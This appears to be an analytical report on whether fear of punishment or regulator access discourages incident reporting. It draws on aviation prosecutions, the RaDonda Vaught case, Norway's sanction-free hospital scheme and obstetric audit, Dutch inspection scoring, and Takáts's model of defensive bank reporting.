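In another Swiss case, a controller still had no final verdict more than four years after being charged. According to an article on SKYbrary, a prosecutor pressed charges in July 2014 based on the accident investigators' public report from 2012. A district court acquitted the controller in April 2016 and recommended that the airport and the air traffic service make systemic improvements. The prosecutor appealed, and in December 2018 the cantonal court in Zurich found the controller negligent. The controller then appealed. Higher courts later acquitted some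 of the controllers convicted in this period, but only after years of proceedings.

The prosecutor's use of the investigators' report gives controllers who learn of the case a reason to say less to accident investigators, whether or not they keep filing routine reports. A count of incident reports would not capture that change, which would show up, if at all, in interviews with investigators or in the time they need to establish what happened.

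The number of aviation reports in Switzerland has risen since 2019. It reached 12,751 in 2024 and 14,972 in 2025, an increase of 17% in one year. Reporting therefore did not collapse across Swiss aviation, but the total is very weak evidence about controllers because it combines reports from every sector. A rise among airline pilots or airport staff could hide a large fall among controllers. Air traffic also recovered after the pandemic, which gave people more to report. Interference with GPS signals has become another source of reports, and pilots can report it without admitting a mistake.

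A count of reports from air traffic controllers alone would be much more informative than a national total, preferably if it included only events to which they had contributed. In the Netherlands, that narrower count fell by 42% over two years. The drop was only 19 reports, too few to notice in a national total of more than 12,000.

### RaDonda Vaught's error and conviction

In December 2017, Vaught took the wrong drug from an automated medicine cabinet at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient, who died. Vaught was helping out on different units and training a new nurse at the time, and had gone to fetch Versed, a sedative. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *What’s changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught’s conviction*, she typed "VE", but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She then used an override that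 gave access to more drugs, typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles.

Vaught reported her error promptly. The hospital dismissed her eight days later, and she later lost her nursing licence. On 25 March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She received three years of probation. Paradiso (2022), in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, writes that the hospital had neglected to report the fatal incident. The reporting path therefore failed at its second stage, the hospital's, after the nurse had completed the first.

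In KFF Health News' *Why Nurses Are Raging and Quitting After the RaDonda Vaught Verdict*, Linda Aiken, a professor of nursing and sociology at the University of Pennsylvania, called the case an outlier but said everyone agreed that it would have "a dampening effect" on reports of errors and near misses. The American Nurses Association gave a similar warning. The district attorney's office answered that the verdict concerned one person's 17 "egregious actions, and inactions" and was not an indictment of the profession. A few nurses supported the conviction, including Scott Shelp, who argued that nurses dishonest enough to hide their errors should leave the profession anyway. But a hospital cannot identify those nurses if they keep quiet, so his argument does not help it learn about errors.

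### What nurses said afterwards

For *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (2024), Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at a teaching hospital in West Virginia between May and July 2022, soon after the verdict. The nurses came from seven specialties, and each had at least nine years of experience. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes.

All eight agreed that publicity about errors might affect whether nurses report them promptly. They thought that colleagues might become reluctant to report a mistake, or might play it down or blame someone else. Nearly all were troubled that Vaught had suffered severe consequences despite following the rules for reporting. Several were as upset by the hospital's conduct as by the prosecutor's. One operating-room nurse said that the hospital had been able to "sit back and watch her burn".

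Some of the nurses also described being disciplined, or threatened with discipline, for minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had not reported them. These accounts are better evidence than their predictions about colleagues, because they describe first-hand experience. They also suggest that the nurses' reluctance to report was partly due to how they had been treated themselves, and not only to the prosecution in Tennessee.

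The interviews suggest that prosecution may harm patient care in ways that a count of incident reports would not measure. Some nurses said they would no longer accept a doctor's spoken instructions and would wait for a written order, even if this delayed treatment. Such caution might prevent some errors, but it might also harm patients who need a drug quickly.

Interviews with eight volunteers from one hospital can explain why a nurse might stay silent, but not how many nurses did, so Dekeseredy and colleagues go too far in concluding that their findings confirm the nursing associations' concerns. The researchers recruited some participants through others, and acknowledge that people less willing to report errors may also be less willing to give an interview. Nobody had interviewed the same nurses before the verdict, and the researchers did not examine the hospital's incident log.

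Many hospital staff were already afraid before the trial, so any later fear should be compared with that baseline. Paradiso cites a survey of 191,977 respondents from 320 hospitals, published by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality in 2021. More than 45% felt that their mistakes were held against them, and more than 59% worried that their mistakes stayed in their personnel file. These figures had improved slightly over the previous decade.

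After a fatal dosing error in Washington State drew heavy publicity in 2011, the state's nurses' association found that half of nurses thought an error would be held against them, and that almost a third were hesitant to report. Dekeseredy and colleagues cite this as evidence of publicity's effect. But half is only a little more than the national figure for 2021, so much of the fear in Washington may have predated the publicity. If the federal survey's questions have stayed the same since the verdict, its later editions could show whether fear rose among nurses in particular.

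### What hospitals counted afterwards

However, the little evidence about actual reports suggests that they increased. A year after the verdict, Becker's Hospital Review contacted leaders at four hospital organisations. Two of them, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey and Cleveland Clinic in Ohio, said that staff were reporting more errors than before. Cleveland Clinic described a "steady increase in the rate of reported events" over nine months.

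Neither organisation gave figures, and both had other explanations for the rise. Covid-19 cases had fallen, which left staff more time to fill in forms. Hackensack had connected its patient records to its reporting system, so clinicians no longer had to switch between them, and had started honouring an employee each month for reporting a "good catch". Cleveland Clinic credited its just culture and its wider safety strategy. Hospitals with falling numbers also had less reason to discuss them with a journalist. At a third organisation, St. Joseph's Health, a vice president warned that one case like Vaught's can destroy trust that took years to build, but she did not say reporting had fallen there.

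These statements make a general collapse of reporting less likely. The conviction could still have discouraged some reporting, since reports might have risen even more without it. Aiken's prediction that nobody would now admit to a near miss looks exaggerated, at least at Hackensack, where the new programme was for events that caused no significant harm.

The verdict's effect is hard to measure properly because nurses all over the country heard about it, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. A researcher could instead compare reports that might incriminate the person filing them with reports that would not, as the Danish forms would allow. Monthly data from a large system, such as Pennsylvania's statewide collection of hospital reports, could show whether reports of medication errors fell relative to reports of equipment failures from late March 2022. The comparison would have to allow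 for the pandemic, which affected both the number of errors and the time available to report them.

Records from medicine cabinets might offer an even better test. Court documents recorded what Vaught had typed, so at least some of these machines keep a detailed history. A hospital could search that history for withdrawals that look like mistakes, such as when a nurse took out one drug and soon exchanged it for another with a similar name, and check how many also appeared in its incident log before and after the verdict. This comparison would come close to measuring the reporting rate itself, for one kind of near miss that normally leaves little trace.

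### Kentucky's law

In March 2024, Kentucky became the first American state to pass a law protecting health workers from criminal liability for unintended harm. House Bill 159 covers acts and omissions in the course of health care. Its exceptions include wilful, malicious and intentional misconduct. Dekeseredy and colleagues welcome the law as a first step towards reducing nurses' fear.

The law removes a punishment that was already very unlikely. Suppose a nurse makes an error that nobody else can discover, and she regards a criminal conviction as 1,000 times as bad as reporting is good. Under the earlier decision rule, she will report the error as long as she thinks the chance of a conviction is below one in 1,000. KFF Health News describes prosecutions like Vaught's as extremely rare, so the true chance is presumably far lower. But nurses may well have overestimated it after weeks of news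 coverage, and the law could make those nurses more willing to report.

Dismissal and losing a licence are more common risks than prosecution, and immunity from prosecution does not remove them. Vaught lost her job more than four years before a jury convicted her. If nurses mainly fear their employers, Kentucky's law should have little effect on reporting. Researchers could check this by comparing reports from hospitals in Kentucky and neighbouring states before and after March 2024. They could also check whether the change differed between hospitals that rarely discipline staff for honest mistakes and those that often do.

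## Whether hospitals report more when the recipient cannot punish

In July 2012, Norway redirected most hospital incident reports from the national health regulator to a body with no power to punish. The regulator can take away a doctor's or nurse's licence, which is a more common threat than prosecution. The number of reports more than quadrupled. But Norway changed several other things at the same time, and a later audit found that obstetric units still recorded fewer than one in ten serious events.

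### The Norwegian change of 2012

Norwegian hospitals have had a legal duty since 1993 to report significant injuries caused by treatment and events that could have caused one. Until 2012 these reports went to the regulator, the Norwegian Board of Health Supervision. The Board's *Report 2008-2011 for MedEvent* (2012) counts 7,756 reports over the four years, of which 19% concerned unnatural deaths.

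The Norwegian Knowledge Centre for the Health Services took over the reporting scheme for adverse events in specialist health care on 1 July 2012, according to FHI's annual report on the scheme, *Årsrapport 2013 for meldeordningen for uønskede hendelser i spesialisthelsetjenesten*. Under the terms set out in the health ministry's 2018 consultation paper, *Høringsnotat om avvikling av meldingsordningen*, nobody could use a report to start a supervisory or criminal case against the person who filed it or anyone else involved. This protection was broader than that in the Danish aviation law, which covered only the person who reported. The criteria for reporting stayed the same, so the increase in reports did not come from a longer list of reportable events, unlike much of the increase at Naviair.

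The regulator kept its access to the most serious events. Since June 2010, hospitals had been required to alert it immediately to any death or significant injury that was unexpected given the known risk. According to the Norwegian Board of Health Supervision's *Could this have happened here?* (2014), a health professional phones the hospital by the next working day after an alert, and the Board may then inspect the hospital or pass the case to the county governor, who supervises health care locally. After July 2012, a hospital with such an event therefore had to report it both to the regulator, which could punish it, and to a second recipient that could not.

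Lippestad, Melby and colleagues evaluated the new scheme for the health ministry in *Evaluering av meldeordning om uønskede hendelser i spesialisthelsetjenesten* (2014). The table combines their counts of ordinary reports with the alerts.

| Year | Ordinary reports | Recipient of ordinary reports | Alerts to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2,059 | Regulator | Duty not yet in force |
| 2010 | 2,265 | Regulator | 72 (from June) |
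| 2011 | 2,146 | Regulator | 140 |
| 2012 | No comparable total | Changed on 1 July | 246 |
| 2013 | 9,531 | Knowledge Centre | 399 |

The increase lasted too long to be a short burst of reports after a publicity campaign. In 2018 the number was about 10,000 a year, according to the ministry's paper.

### Which reports increased

Almost all the additional reports were about events that had not seriously injured anyone. The two recipients used different severity scales, but their top two categories are roughly comparable.

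| Outcome for the patient | 2011 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 435 | 313 |
| Significant injury | 723 | 760 |
| Lesser injury, no injury or near miss | 984 | 5,546 |
| Not classified | | 526 |

Lippestad and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why reports of the most serious injuries stayed flat. Hospitals may have reported nearly all serious injuries before 2012, which left little room for an increase. Or they may have failed to report many serious injuries under both schemes, in which case changing who received the reports did not fix the problem. The evaluation lacked the data to choose between these explanations, but the obstetric audit described below strongly favours the second.

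Reports of deaths and significant injuries may also have grown more than the published counts show. The breakdown for 2013 covers only 7,145 of the 9,531 reports. If the rest had the same mix, hospitals reported about 418 deaths and 1,014 significant injuries that year. Deaths would then be slightly below the 2011 figure and significant injuries 40% above it. Even so, lesser events would account for most of the growth in reports.

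### Other explanations for the increase

The new legal protection applied equally throughout Norway, but the increase in reports varied widely by region. Between 2011 and 2013, reports roughly tripled in the northern health region, from 215 to 667, and rose twelvefold in the western region, from 193 to 2,383. Something other than the law must explain the difference, and Lippestad and colleagues point to how well each region's internal reporting systems had worked before and after the change.

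One likely cause is that some hospitals stopped screening reports before sending them. Under the old scheme, a hospital had about two months to examine an event before reporting it, according to staff in one quality department. The new scheme set a 24-hour deadline and let hospitals connect their internal systems directly to the Knowledge Centre. In a 2013 survey that Lippestad and colleagues cite, nine of 26 respondents said that reports went straight from the employee to the Centre. Fifteen said the quality department looked at them first, and two said the employee's manager did.

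Direct reporting brought in many events that did not meet the legal criteria. At one hospital, internal review found that about half of the direct reports were not reportable. If the same share applied nationally, the 9,531 reports in 2013 would fall to about 4,800, still more than twice the 2011 number. But this is one hospital's estimate, and we would need to know how many events of the same kind hospitals had screened out before 2012. An employee at the Knowledge Centre thought the jump in reports showed how much quality departments had previously held back.

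So part of the increase probably happened at the second stage of the reporting path, where the organisation decides what to pass on. Staff may have written as many internal reports as before while the hospital forwarded more of them. But some hospitals told the evaluators that internal reports had also risen, and one credited its own work on reporting culture. Comparing internal counts at hospitals with and without screening would show how much each stage contributed, and would need only data the hospitals already hold.

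Alerts to the regulator nearly tripled between 2011 and 2013 (last column of the first table), although the regulator could act on every one. This also weakens the case that the lack of sanctions explains the increase in reports to the Knowledge Centre. People whom Lippestad and colleagues interviewed saw no reason to think that serious events had become more common. They thought that hospitals had needed time to learn about the duty to alert the regulator. The same publicity and training could also have increased reports to the Knowledge Centre.

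### What hospital staff said about fear

Lippestad and colleagues asked hospitals whether it mattered that the new recipient could not punish anyone. The most common view was that people had greatly exaggerated the fear of sanctions. An employee in one quality department recalled the regulator opening a case against a staff member perhaps once or twice in six years. Another hospital said its staff were more likely to want the regulator to know about a risk than to hope it never heard about their mistake.

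Others disagreed. A quality coordinator at one hospital called the change "a small paradigm shift". In his experience, people who reported had risked unpleasant consequences for themselves and their colleagues, and this threat had faded. Respondents at a few other hospitals also thought staff had become less afraid. One noted that doctors knew more than other staff about the earlier risk of sanctions, which suggests the change may have mattered more to doctors than to nurses.

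Many of these answers came from quality departments and managers, who are badly placed to know what nurses on the wards fear. They may also have disliked the suggestion that their hospital had a culture of fear. Some ward staff barely knew the scheme existed, so its legal protection probably did little to reassure them. One nurse said she did not know when to send a report to the Knowledge Centre.

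The scheme also did little to reduce staff's fear of their employers. Reports reached the Knowledge Centre without names, but staff usually had to log in to their hospital's own system to write them, so managers knew who the writers were. Hospitals defended this because they needed to ask the writer what had happened. A caseworker at the Centre believed that people who reported too much faced fairly strong sanctions locally, and that anonymity inside the hospital would have produced even more reports.

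The pattern of reports after the Norwegian change is another reason not to dismiss fear of the regulator. The change removed that fear only for lesser events, because hospitals still had to alert the regulator to unexpected deaths and serious injuries. Reports of lesser events then rose steeply while reports of grave ones hardly rose, as we would expect if fear had been holding reports back. The end of screening would produce the same pattern, since a quality department is more likely to hold back a near miss than a death. The rise in alerts to the regulator is evidence against fear, but alerts could rise as hospitals learn about the new duty even if fear still suppresses some of them.

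### The audit of 12 obstetric units

A better test compares the reports with a record of what happened. *Adverse events reporting by obstetric units in Norway* (Johansen, Braut and colleagues, 2021) does this using the national birth register, to which hospitals must report every birth. It covers three kinds of event in 2014: birth asphyxia, in which the baby is short of oxygen; shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck; and severe bleeding in the mother. Each event had to meet a threshold of severity, which for bleeding was a loss of more than 1.5 litres of blood or a transfusion.

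The regulator collected the medical records and the units' own incident reports from 12 of the country's 49 obstetric units. It chose six units that it considered high-risk based on earlier inspections, and six at random. The register listed 553 events among 17,323 births. The researchers removed 21 cases with wrong codes or incomplete records and eight duplicates, leaving 524.

| Event | In the birth register | In the unit's own reporting system | Share |
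|---|---|---|---|
| Birth asphyxia | 103 | 27 | 26% |
| Shoulder dystocia | 60 | 5 | 8% |
| Severe bleeding | 361 | 17 | 5% |
| All events | 524 | 49 | 9% |

Central authorities had received reports of only 39 of these events (7.4%), including eight alerts to the regulator. Two years after Norway introduced sanction-free reporting, more than 90% of the events had not been reported at either level.

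Staff at the Norwegian units never recorded most of the events in the units' own systems. If those systems included all 39 events known to the authorities, the units passed on four out of every five events they had recorded. American hospitals passed on a much smaller share of the recorded events that they had to report. The Norwegian units were therefore fairly willing to send the reports they had to a recipient that could not punish them.

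Some of these events may not have been reportable, since a woman can bleed heavily after a birth in which nobody did anything wrong, and Norwegian law leaves some room for judgement. However, the researchers had reviewed the care in these cases and found failures of diagnosis or treatment in 56% of them, or about 294 events. Even if all 49 internal reports concerned these failures, the units would have recorded only 17% of them.

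Staff were more likely to report the worst events. They reported 29 of the 149 that the researchers classed as very serious (19%), but only 20 of the other 375 (5%). This supports the filter model, in which minor cases drop out first. It doesn't show why they drop out, because a baby's death is both harder to hide and harder to regard as routine than a heavy bleed from which the mother recovers.

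Johansen and colleagues also judged that 23 of the 49 recorded analyses lacked adequate information about the event, a proper assessment of the birth or any proposal for improvement. They suspect this was partly because members of hospital quality councils did not always know enough about obstetrics.

The audit cannot show whether the 2012 change improved reporting, because nobody made the same count for an earlier year. Coverage might have been even worse under the old scheme. But the audit does rule out, at least for obstetrics, the explanation that national totals stayed flat because hospitals were already reporting nearly all serious events.

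### What the audit shows about surveillance

The six units that the regulator considered high-risk reported 15 of 215 events internally (7.0%), and the six randomly chosen units reported 32 of 309 (10.4%). These 47 reports are two fewer than the audit's total. The comparison does not establish whether a regulator's attention discourages reporting. The gap was not statistically significant, but that does not show that attention makes no difference.

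Staff could not have been reacting to the audit when they decided whether to report, because the events happened in 2014 and the regulator did not ask for the records until 2016. The regulator had become concerned about the high-risk units because of what it saw in earlier inspections, and its concern might have affected their later reporting. But weak management might instead have caused both the problems that worried inspectors and the neglect of incident reports.

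The sample is also too small to rule out an important effect in either direction. If we treat each event as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points lower in the high-risk units to about 1 point higher. The uncertainty is actually greater, because each group had only six units, and events in the same unit occur under the same managers and habits.

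Unit size may also have distorted the comparison. Medium-sized units reported 15% of their events, small ones 10% and large ones 5%. Johansen and colleagues suggest that size mattered more than whether the regulator considered a unit high-risk, but they did not compare high-risk and other units of the same size, which would have been difficult with only 12 units.

The regulator could still use the audit to test the effect of its own attention. It sent all 12 units a detailed report on their performance. If it repeated the count for a later year and included some of the 37 units it had not audited, it could see whether the audited ones had improved more. The fairest comparison would use the six units that it chose at random.

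### Why Norway gave up the scheme

In 2018 the health ministry proposed to end sanction-free reporting. Hospitals were filing more reports than ever, but the ministry doubted that anyone learned enough from them. It pointed out that the scheme had published only six learning notes for hospitals in 2016 and five in 2017, from roughly 10,000 reports a year. No study had shown that the reports made patients safer, and the ministry wanted to spend the scheme's annual budget of about nine million kroner on something else. It also planned to extend the duty to alert the regulator from hospitals to the whole health and care service.

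In the 2013 survey, 17 of 31 hospital respondents said that the Knowledge Centre's replies to individual reports were of very little use. Some missed getting specific advice from the regulator. One hospital thought that managers short of money might now settle for whatever improvements they could afford, whereas the regulator could previously have sent the case back and demanded more.

The regulator also lost information. The Knowledge Centre had to warn it if reports suggested a serious failure in a hospital's systems, but sent no such warning in 2013. Lippestad and colleagues questioned whether there had really been nothing to warn about or the Centre's methods were too weak to detect such failures. Hospitals may therefore report more to a recipient that cannot punish them, but the regulator may not learn about more of the dangers they report.

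The ministry acknowledged that the lack of sanctions might have led to more reports. It also recognised that hospital staff might report less internally once the scheme ended, an unintended effect that it said could weaken patient safety. The Norwegian Medical Association asked the ministry to reconsider and to find out why the scheme had not produced the intended learning. Norway's parliament took up the proposal in its 2018–19 session, and the scheme has since ended.

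The end of the scheme created a second natural experiment. If the lack of sanctions had encouraged staff to report, internal reports of lesser events should have fallen afterwards, particularly at hospitals where staff knew the scheme well. Studying those internal counts would be more informative than the national totals from 2012, because hospitals kept their electronic systems and the means of reporting changed much less.

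The evidence for the later period is less precise. *Meldekultur og læring av uønskede pasienthendelser* (2023), by Ukom, the state commission that investigates serious events in health care, found signs that hospitals still failed to report many such events. Hospitals also failed to report many in 2014, so this finding does not show that ending the scheme did harm.

Staff in the present system do face some risk from the regulator. *External inspection approaches and involvement of stakeholders’ views in inspection* (Øyri, Wiig and colleagues, 2024) reports that county governors registered 4,473 cases of serious incidents in 2021 and sent 225 of them, about one in 20, to the Board for possible action against individuals. The chance that reporting an incident leads to punishment is probably lower, since the Board need not act on every case it receives, and patients and relatives can report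 incidents too. But in the earlier example of an error that nobody else can discover, one in 20 was the point at which people stop reporting. A nurse who thinks losing her licence would be much worse than the punishment in that example would stop at a lower chance.

### England and the United States

England moved in the opposite direction from Norway, making the reporting of serious incidents compulsory in 2010. Reports kept growing even though the hospital regulator used the counts, so large numbers of reports are possible when a regulator has access. But the growth mostly reflected the spread of the reporting system, and most reports concerned harmless events. The total is therefore very weak evidence of whether staff became more or less willing to report a serious error.

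Because the new duty applied only to serious incidents, researchers could run a better test by comparing the change in reports of severe harm and death with the change in reports of harmless events over the same period. If regulator access and mandatory reporting frightened staff, reports of serious incidents should have lagged behind reports of harmless ones, or staff should have begun to label borderline cases as less severe.

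In the English study by Howell and colleagues, hospitals filed somewhat more reports if their staff said that management encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26), told them about incidents (0.23) or explained what had changed as a result (0.20). These correlations are about as strong as those for confidentiality and punishment mentioned earlier. With fewer than 150 hospitals, the differences between such weak correlations could easily be chance, so the survey does not show that feedback matters more than fear.

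Lawsuits are another source of fear. The study's detailed results show no significant relationship between legal claims and the total number of reports, so its summary is misleading when it links more reporting to fewer claims.

The United States tried to protect reports from those lawsuits with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Under the act, hospitals can send reports to specialised patient safety organisations, and the material they prepare for this purpose is generally confidential and privileged, so litigants cannot obtain it. The protection does not cover the patient's medical record, and hospitals must still meet their reporting duties under state law.

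Even with strong legal protection available, hospitals have missed about half or more of the harm to patients. In 2012 the health department's inspector general found that incident reporting systems had captured about 14% of harm events among Medicare patients. In the 2025 review described earlier, the figure was 35%, not counting the unclear cases. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the later figure also includes events captured by surveillance systems, which can detect an event without anyone choosing to report it. Both figures come from after the law passed, so we cannot use them to measure its effect.

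### Fear compared with other reasons

American hospitals mostly attributed missing reports to how staff defined a reportable event. In the 2012 review, hospital administrators said that staff did not report 62% of all harm events because they did not consider them reportable. Another 25% were events that staff normally reported but had not reported this time. Even if fear explained every case in this second group, it would explain fewer than half as many missing reports as staff's views of what was reportable. The 2025 review also traced many omissions to narrow definitions.

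Norwegian staff had similar trouble with definitions. The law there excluded injuries that fell within the normal risk of treatment. The Norwegian Board of Health Supervision gives the example of an operation for bowel cancer, which carries a risk of death of about 1% and a 10% risk of serious complications. If a patient dies afterwards, staff may be unable to tell whether the death was an incident or part of the normal risk. Hospitals also set their own thresholds. One switched from reporting every fall to reporting only those that caused an injury, which would lower its count even if staff were no more afraid to report.

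The obstetric audit suggests that written definitions are not enough to get events reported. Nine of the 12 units had guidelines on which events to report, yet the 12 units together recorded only 9% of the events. Norway's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, concluded in its 2016–17 report that whether staff report an event depends on the local culture in their unit and professional group. That is a plausible explanation of why results differed so much under the same national rules, but "culture" can include fear of a particular manager as well as habit.

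There is less direct evidence about workload. Norwegian hospitals whose internal systems were connected to the Knowledge Centre complained less than those that had to fill in a separate web form. One manager admitted that he might leave a report of yet another damaged tooth for a week or more. These examples show that extra work delays reports and annoys people, but not how many reports it prevents. Reports increased after 2012, but easier reporting was not the only change, so the increase is not good evidence of the effect of workload.

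The reasons people give for not reporting are also limited evidence, because it is easier to tell an inspector that an event did not seem reportable than to admit that everyone was afraid to report it. In the American reviews, the hospitals gave the reasons, and they had an interest in the more innocent explanation. Fear can also reduce reporting indirectly, because a hospital that worries about lawsuits or inspections has a reason to define harm narrowly. Over time, its staff may follow that definition without being afraid themselves.

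On balance, the evidence suggests that misunderstanding and narrow definitions keep more hospital injuries out of the records than fear of regulators does. Removing the regulator's power to punish fell far short of solving under-reporting in Norway, and most of the missing obstetric events never reached even the hospital's own system. The evidence that workload causes under-reporting is weaker. Fear of colleagues and managers remains a serious rival explanation, because none of these reforms removed it.

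The conclusion is also much better supported for injuries than for near misses. The birth register and the American reviews could count only events that left a trace in a patient's record. Many near misses leave none, so audits of this kind cannot show why staff did not report them. Norwegian reports of near misses and minor events also rose the most after 2012. Fear of the regulator may have held back many such reports, but nobody has yet separated its effect from that of the new electronic systems.

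## Whether access changes what is written

A hospital can file as many reports as before, but its regulator will learn less from them if they have become guarded, trivial or late. In the Norwegian obstetric audit, nearly half of the analyses that units had recorded were thin, which may be a sign of this. There is more evidence from the Netherlands, where hospitals must send the regulator their own investigation of every serious incident and inspectors grade each one.

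### How Dutch inspectors grade investigations

Dutch law calls these incidents sentinel events, meaning unintended and unexpected events, related to the quality of care, that killed or seriously harmed a patient. The hospital conducts its own investigation and must send the findings to the national healthcare inspectorate within eight weeks. The inspectorate reads these reports and can also take enforcement action.

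In 2012 the inspectorate stopped concentrating on what had gone wrong medically and began to judge how well the hospital had investigated. *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (Leistikow, Mulder and colleagues, 2016) describes the inspectors' questionnaire, which is based on a World Health Organization draft. Inspectors check, for example, whether everyone directly involved contributed, whether the investigators asked "why" often enough to reach the underlying causes, and whether the recommendations address those causes. The score is the percentage of relevant questions that the hospital dealt with adequately. The inspectorate doesn't publish the scores, but it discusses them with each hospital's board once a year.

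The average score rose from 64% to 78% between July 2013 and August 2015. All four authors had posts at the inspectorate, so they were describing the results of their own system. *How incident reporting systems can stimulate social and participative learning* (De Kam, Kok and colleagues, 2020) followed the scores until March 2019, covering 4,667 reports, and grouped the hospitals by their average first-year score.

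| Hospitals, by first-year score | Average at the start | Average in early 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20 | 58.6% | 88.8% |
| Middle 40 | 67.3% | 87.4% |
| Highest 20 | 79.8% | 90.0% |

The lowest group would have caught up somewhat anyway, because some of its hospitals were probably just unlucky in the first year. But luck can't explain why all three groups improved.

De Kam and colleagues acknowledge that the scores cannot show whether hospitals became better at investigating or better at writing what inspectors wanted to read. Their interviews show that hospitals did write for the inspector. The chair of one investigation committee said the committee would add whatever the inspectorate asked for, even the number of hours spent, because "we want to score 100%." An investigator at another hospital sometimes doubted that a patient's family could add anything, but involved them to satisfy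 the inspectorate.

The scores also became more alike, with the standard deviation in the lowest group falling from 18.6 to 7.4 points. This could be because hospitals copied the same template or because they all learned to investigate properly. Scores close to 100% also have little room to differ.

Some of the improvement went beyond wording. Hospitals trained permanent investigation teams and began routinely asking patients or relatives for their accounts, which few had done in 2013. De Kam and colleagues therefore reject the view that hospitals had only learned to meet formal requirements, but they are less impressed by the recommendations. Inspectors score these on whether they fit the analysis, not whether they make care safer. One investigator had seen a recommendation disappear when a new manager arrived.

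### What a high score can miss

A report can meet every criterion and still leave out something essential. *Pedagogy of regulation* (Kok, Leistikow and Bal, 2019) draws on seven months of fieldwork among the inspectors in 2015. In one case, the inspectorate closed the file because the hospital's report met all the criteria, but later learned that the hospital had left out essential medical details. The omission could have been deliberate or careless. One inspector blamed the scoring method for drawing attention away from the medical content.

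Hospitals have a practical reason to write reports that score well on the questionnaire. If a report scores at least 80% and the case is not too complex, the inspector can close the case without discussing it with the team. The inspectorate did not check whether hospitals made the improvements they promised.

The inspectors feared that criticism would discourage reporting. Kok and colleagues describe how inspectors softened their letters to hospitals, and one warned that an unsatisfactory score would "only scare them off". Yet the number of sentinel events hospitals reported rose from 515 in 2009 to 1,030 in 2018. Mild feedback may have helped, but expectations had also changed. An inspector told de Kam and colleagues that a hospital with no reported events used to look like the best but now looked suspicious.

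Leistikow and colleagues concede that staff may always feel some fear, and that this may make their analyses less open. They hope that patients and relatives can act as an outside check. In the earlier decision rule, a relative who can contradict the hospital's account raises q, the chance that someone discovers an omission. But relatives see little of what happens in an operating theatre, and investigators usually decide beforehand what to ask them. The inspectors also recognise that involving relatives may make hospitals more uneasy.

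There is therefore strong Dutch evidence that hospitals adapt their reports to the inspector's criteria, but only weak evidence on whether access makes those reports less frank. Hospitals were already sending reports to the inspectorate before it introduced the scores, so there is no earlier period without access for comparison. A comparison within each hospital may be possible, because hospitals also investigate less serious incidents and don't have to send those analyses to the inspectorate. Suppose the same mistake seriously harms one patient and barely harms another. If staff write more cautiously for the inspectorate, the analysis of the less serious case should be more open about individual decisions and doubts.

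### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

Punishing people for failing to report can produce too many reports. American banks have to file a suspicious activity report when they suspect a customer is laundering money. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a government agency that passes them to investigators. A bank risks a fine if it misses a case, but not if it reports an innocent customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) analyses what a bank does under these rules.

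The model has one bank, one government and one transfer of money, which is probably legal. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer, and then receives a signal that is either high or low. A high signal makes money laundering more likely but doesn't prove it. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. It cannot express in the report how strong its suspicion is. If the government later proves that an unreported transfer was money laundering, it fines the bank. A bank that has seen the signal therefore reports when

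β·I·F > c

Here β is the chance of money laundering given the signal, and I is the chance that the government uncovers money laundering in a transfer the bank did not report. F is the fine and c is the cost of filing a report.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 transfers are money laundering and that the signal is right 80% of the time. The signal is high for 80 of the 100 criminal transfers and 180 of the 900 legal ones, so the chance of money laundering is 31% after a high signal (80 in 260) and 2.7% after a low one (20 in 740). Suppose also that a report costs 1, monitoring a transfer costs 0.5, and the government uncovers one in ten cases of unreported money laundering.

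| Fine | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 transfers | Share that are money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 95 | Doesn't monitor or report | 0 | |
| 95 to 370 | Reports only after a high signal | 260 | 31% |
| Above 370 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 10% |

The lower limit is the fine at which monitoring saves the bank as much as it costs. Monitoring lets the bank report 80 of the 100 criminal transfers, which reduces its fines by an average of 0.08 × 0.1 × F per transfer. Monitoring and reporting cost an average of 0.5 + 0.26 = 0.76 per transfer, so F must be at least 95. The upper limit is the fine above which the bank reports even the transfers it considers almost certainly innocent. After a low signal, the expected fine for not reporting is 0.027 × 0.1 × F, which exceeds the cost of a report once F passes 370.

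The government then learns nothing from the reports, because it already knew that 10% of transfers were criminal. In Takáts's model, the government prosecutes no more money laundering than it would without reports, and the bank has wasted money on monitoring and paperwork.

One remedy is to lower the fine. Another is to charge the bank a fee for each report, so that false alarms cost it something. If a fee raises the cost of a report from 1 to 2, the upper limit in the example rises from 370 to 740, and a bank facing a fine of 400 becomes selective again. The model also implies that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would then investigate more, which itself makes not reporting riskier. If the government uncovered one in five unreported cases instead of one in ten, the upper limit would fall from 370 to 185.

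### Evidence of over-reporting

The American trends that Takáts describes fit the model. Fines rose in the decade before 2006, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and one bank, AmSouth, paid $50 million. Banks filed more reports, but prosecutions for money laundering fell, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. Regulators identified "defensive filing". These trends are suggestive, but prosecutions also depend on investigators' budgets and priorities, which may have shifted towards terrorism after 2001.

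*Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) reports that in most countries, fear of sanctions for not reporting led banks and other private firms to file more reports with lower-quality information. The Netherlands was an exception, which Gara and colleagues link to supervisors there relying more on education than on harsh sanctions.

Gara and colleagues also tested the theory directly on 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013. Inspected banks filed about 18% more suspicious transaction reports than expected from a comparison with similar uninspected banks. The increase came from inspections that led to formal action, from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. High-quality reports increased too, which Gara and colleagues take as evidence against crying wolf.

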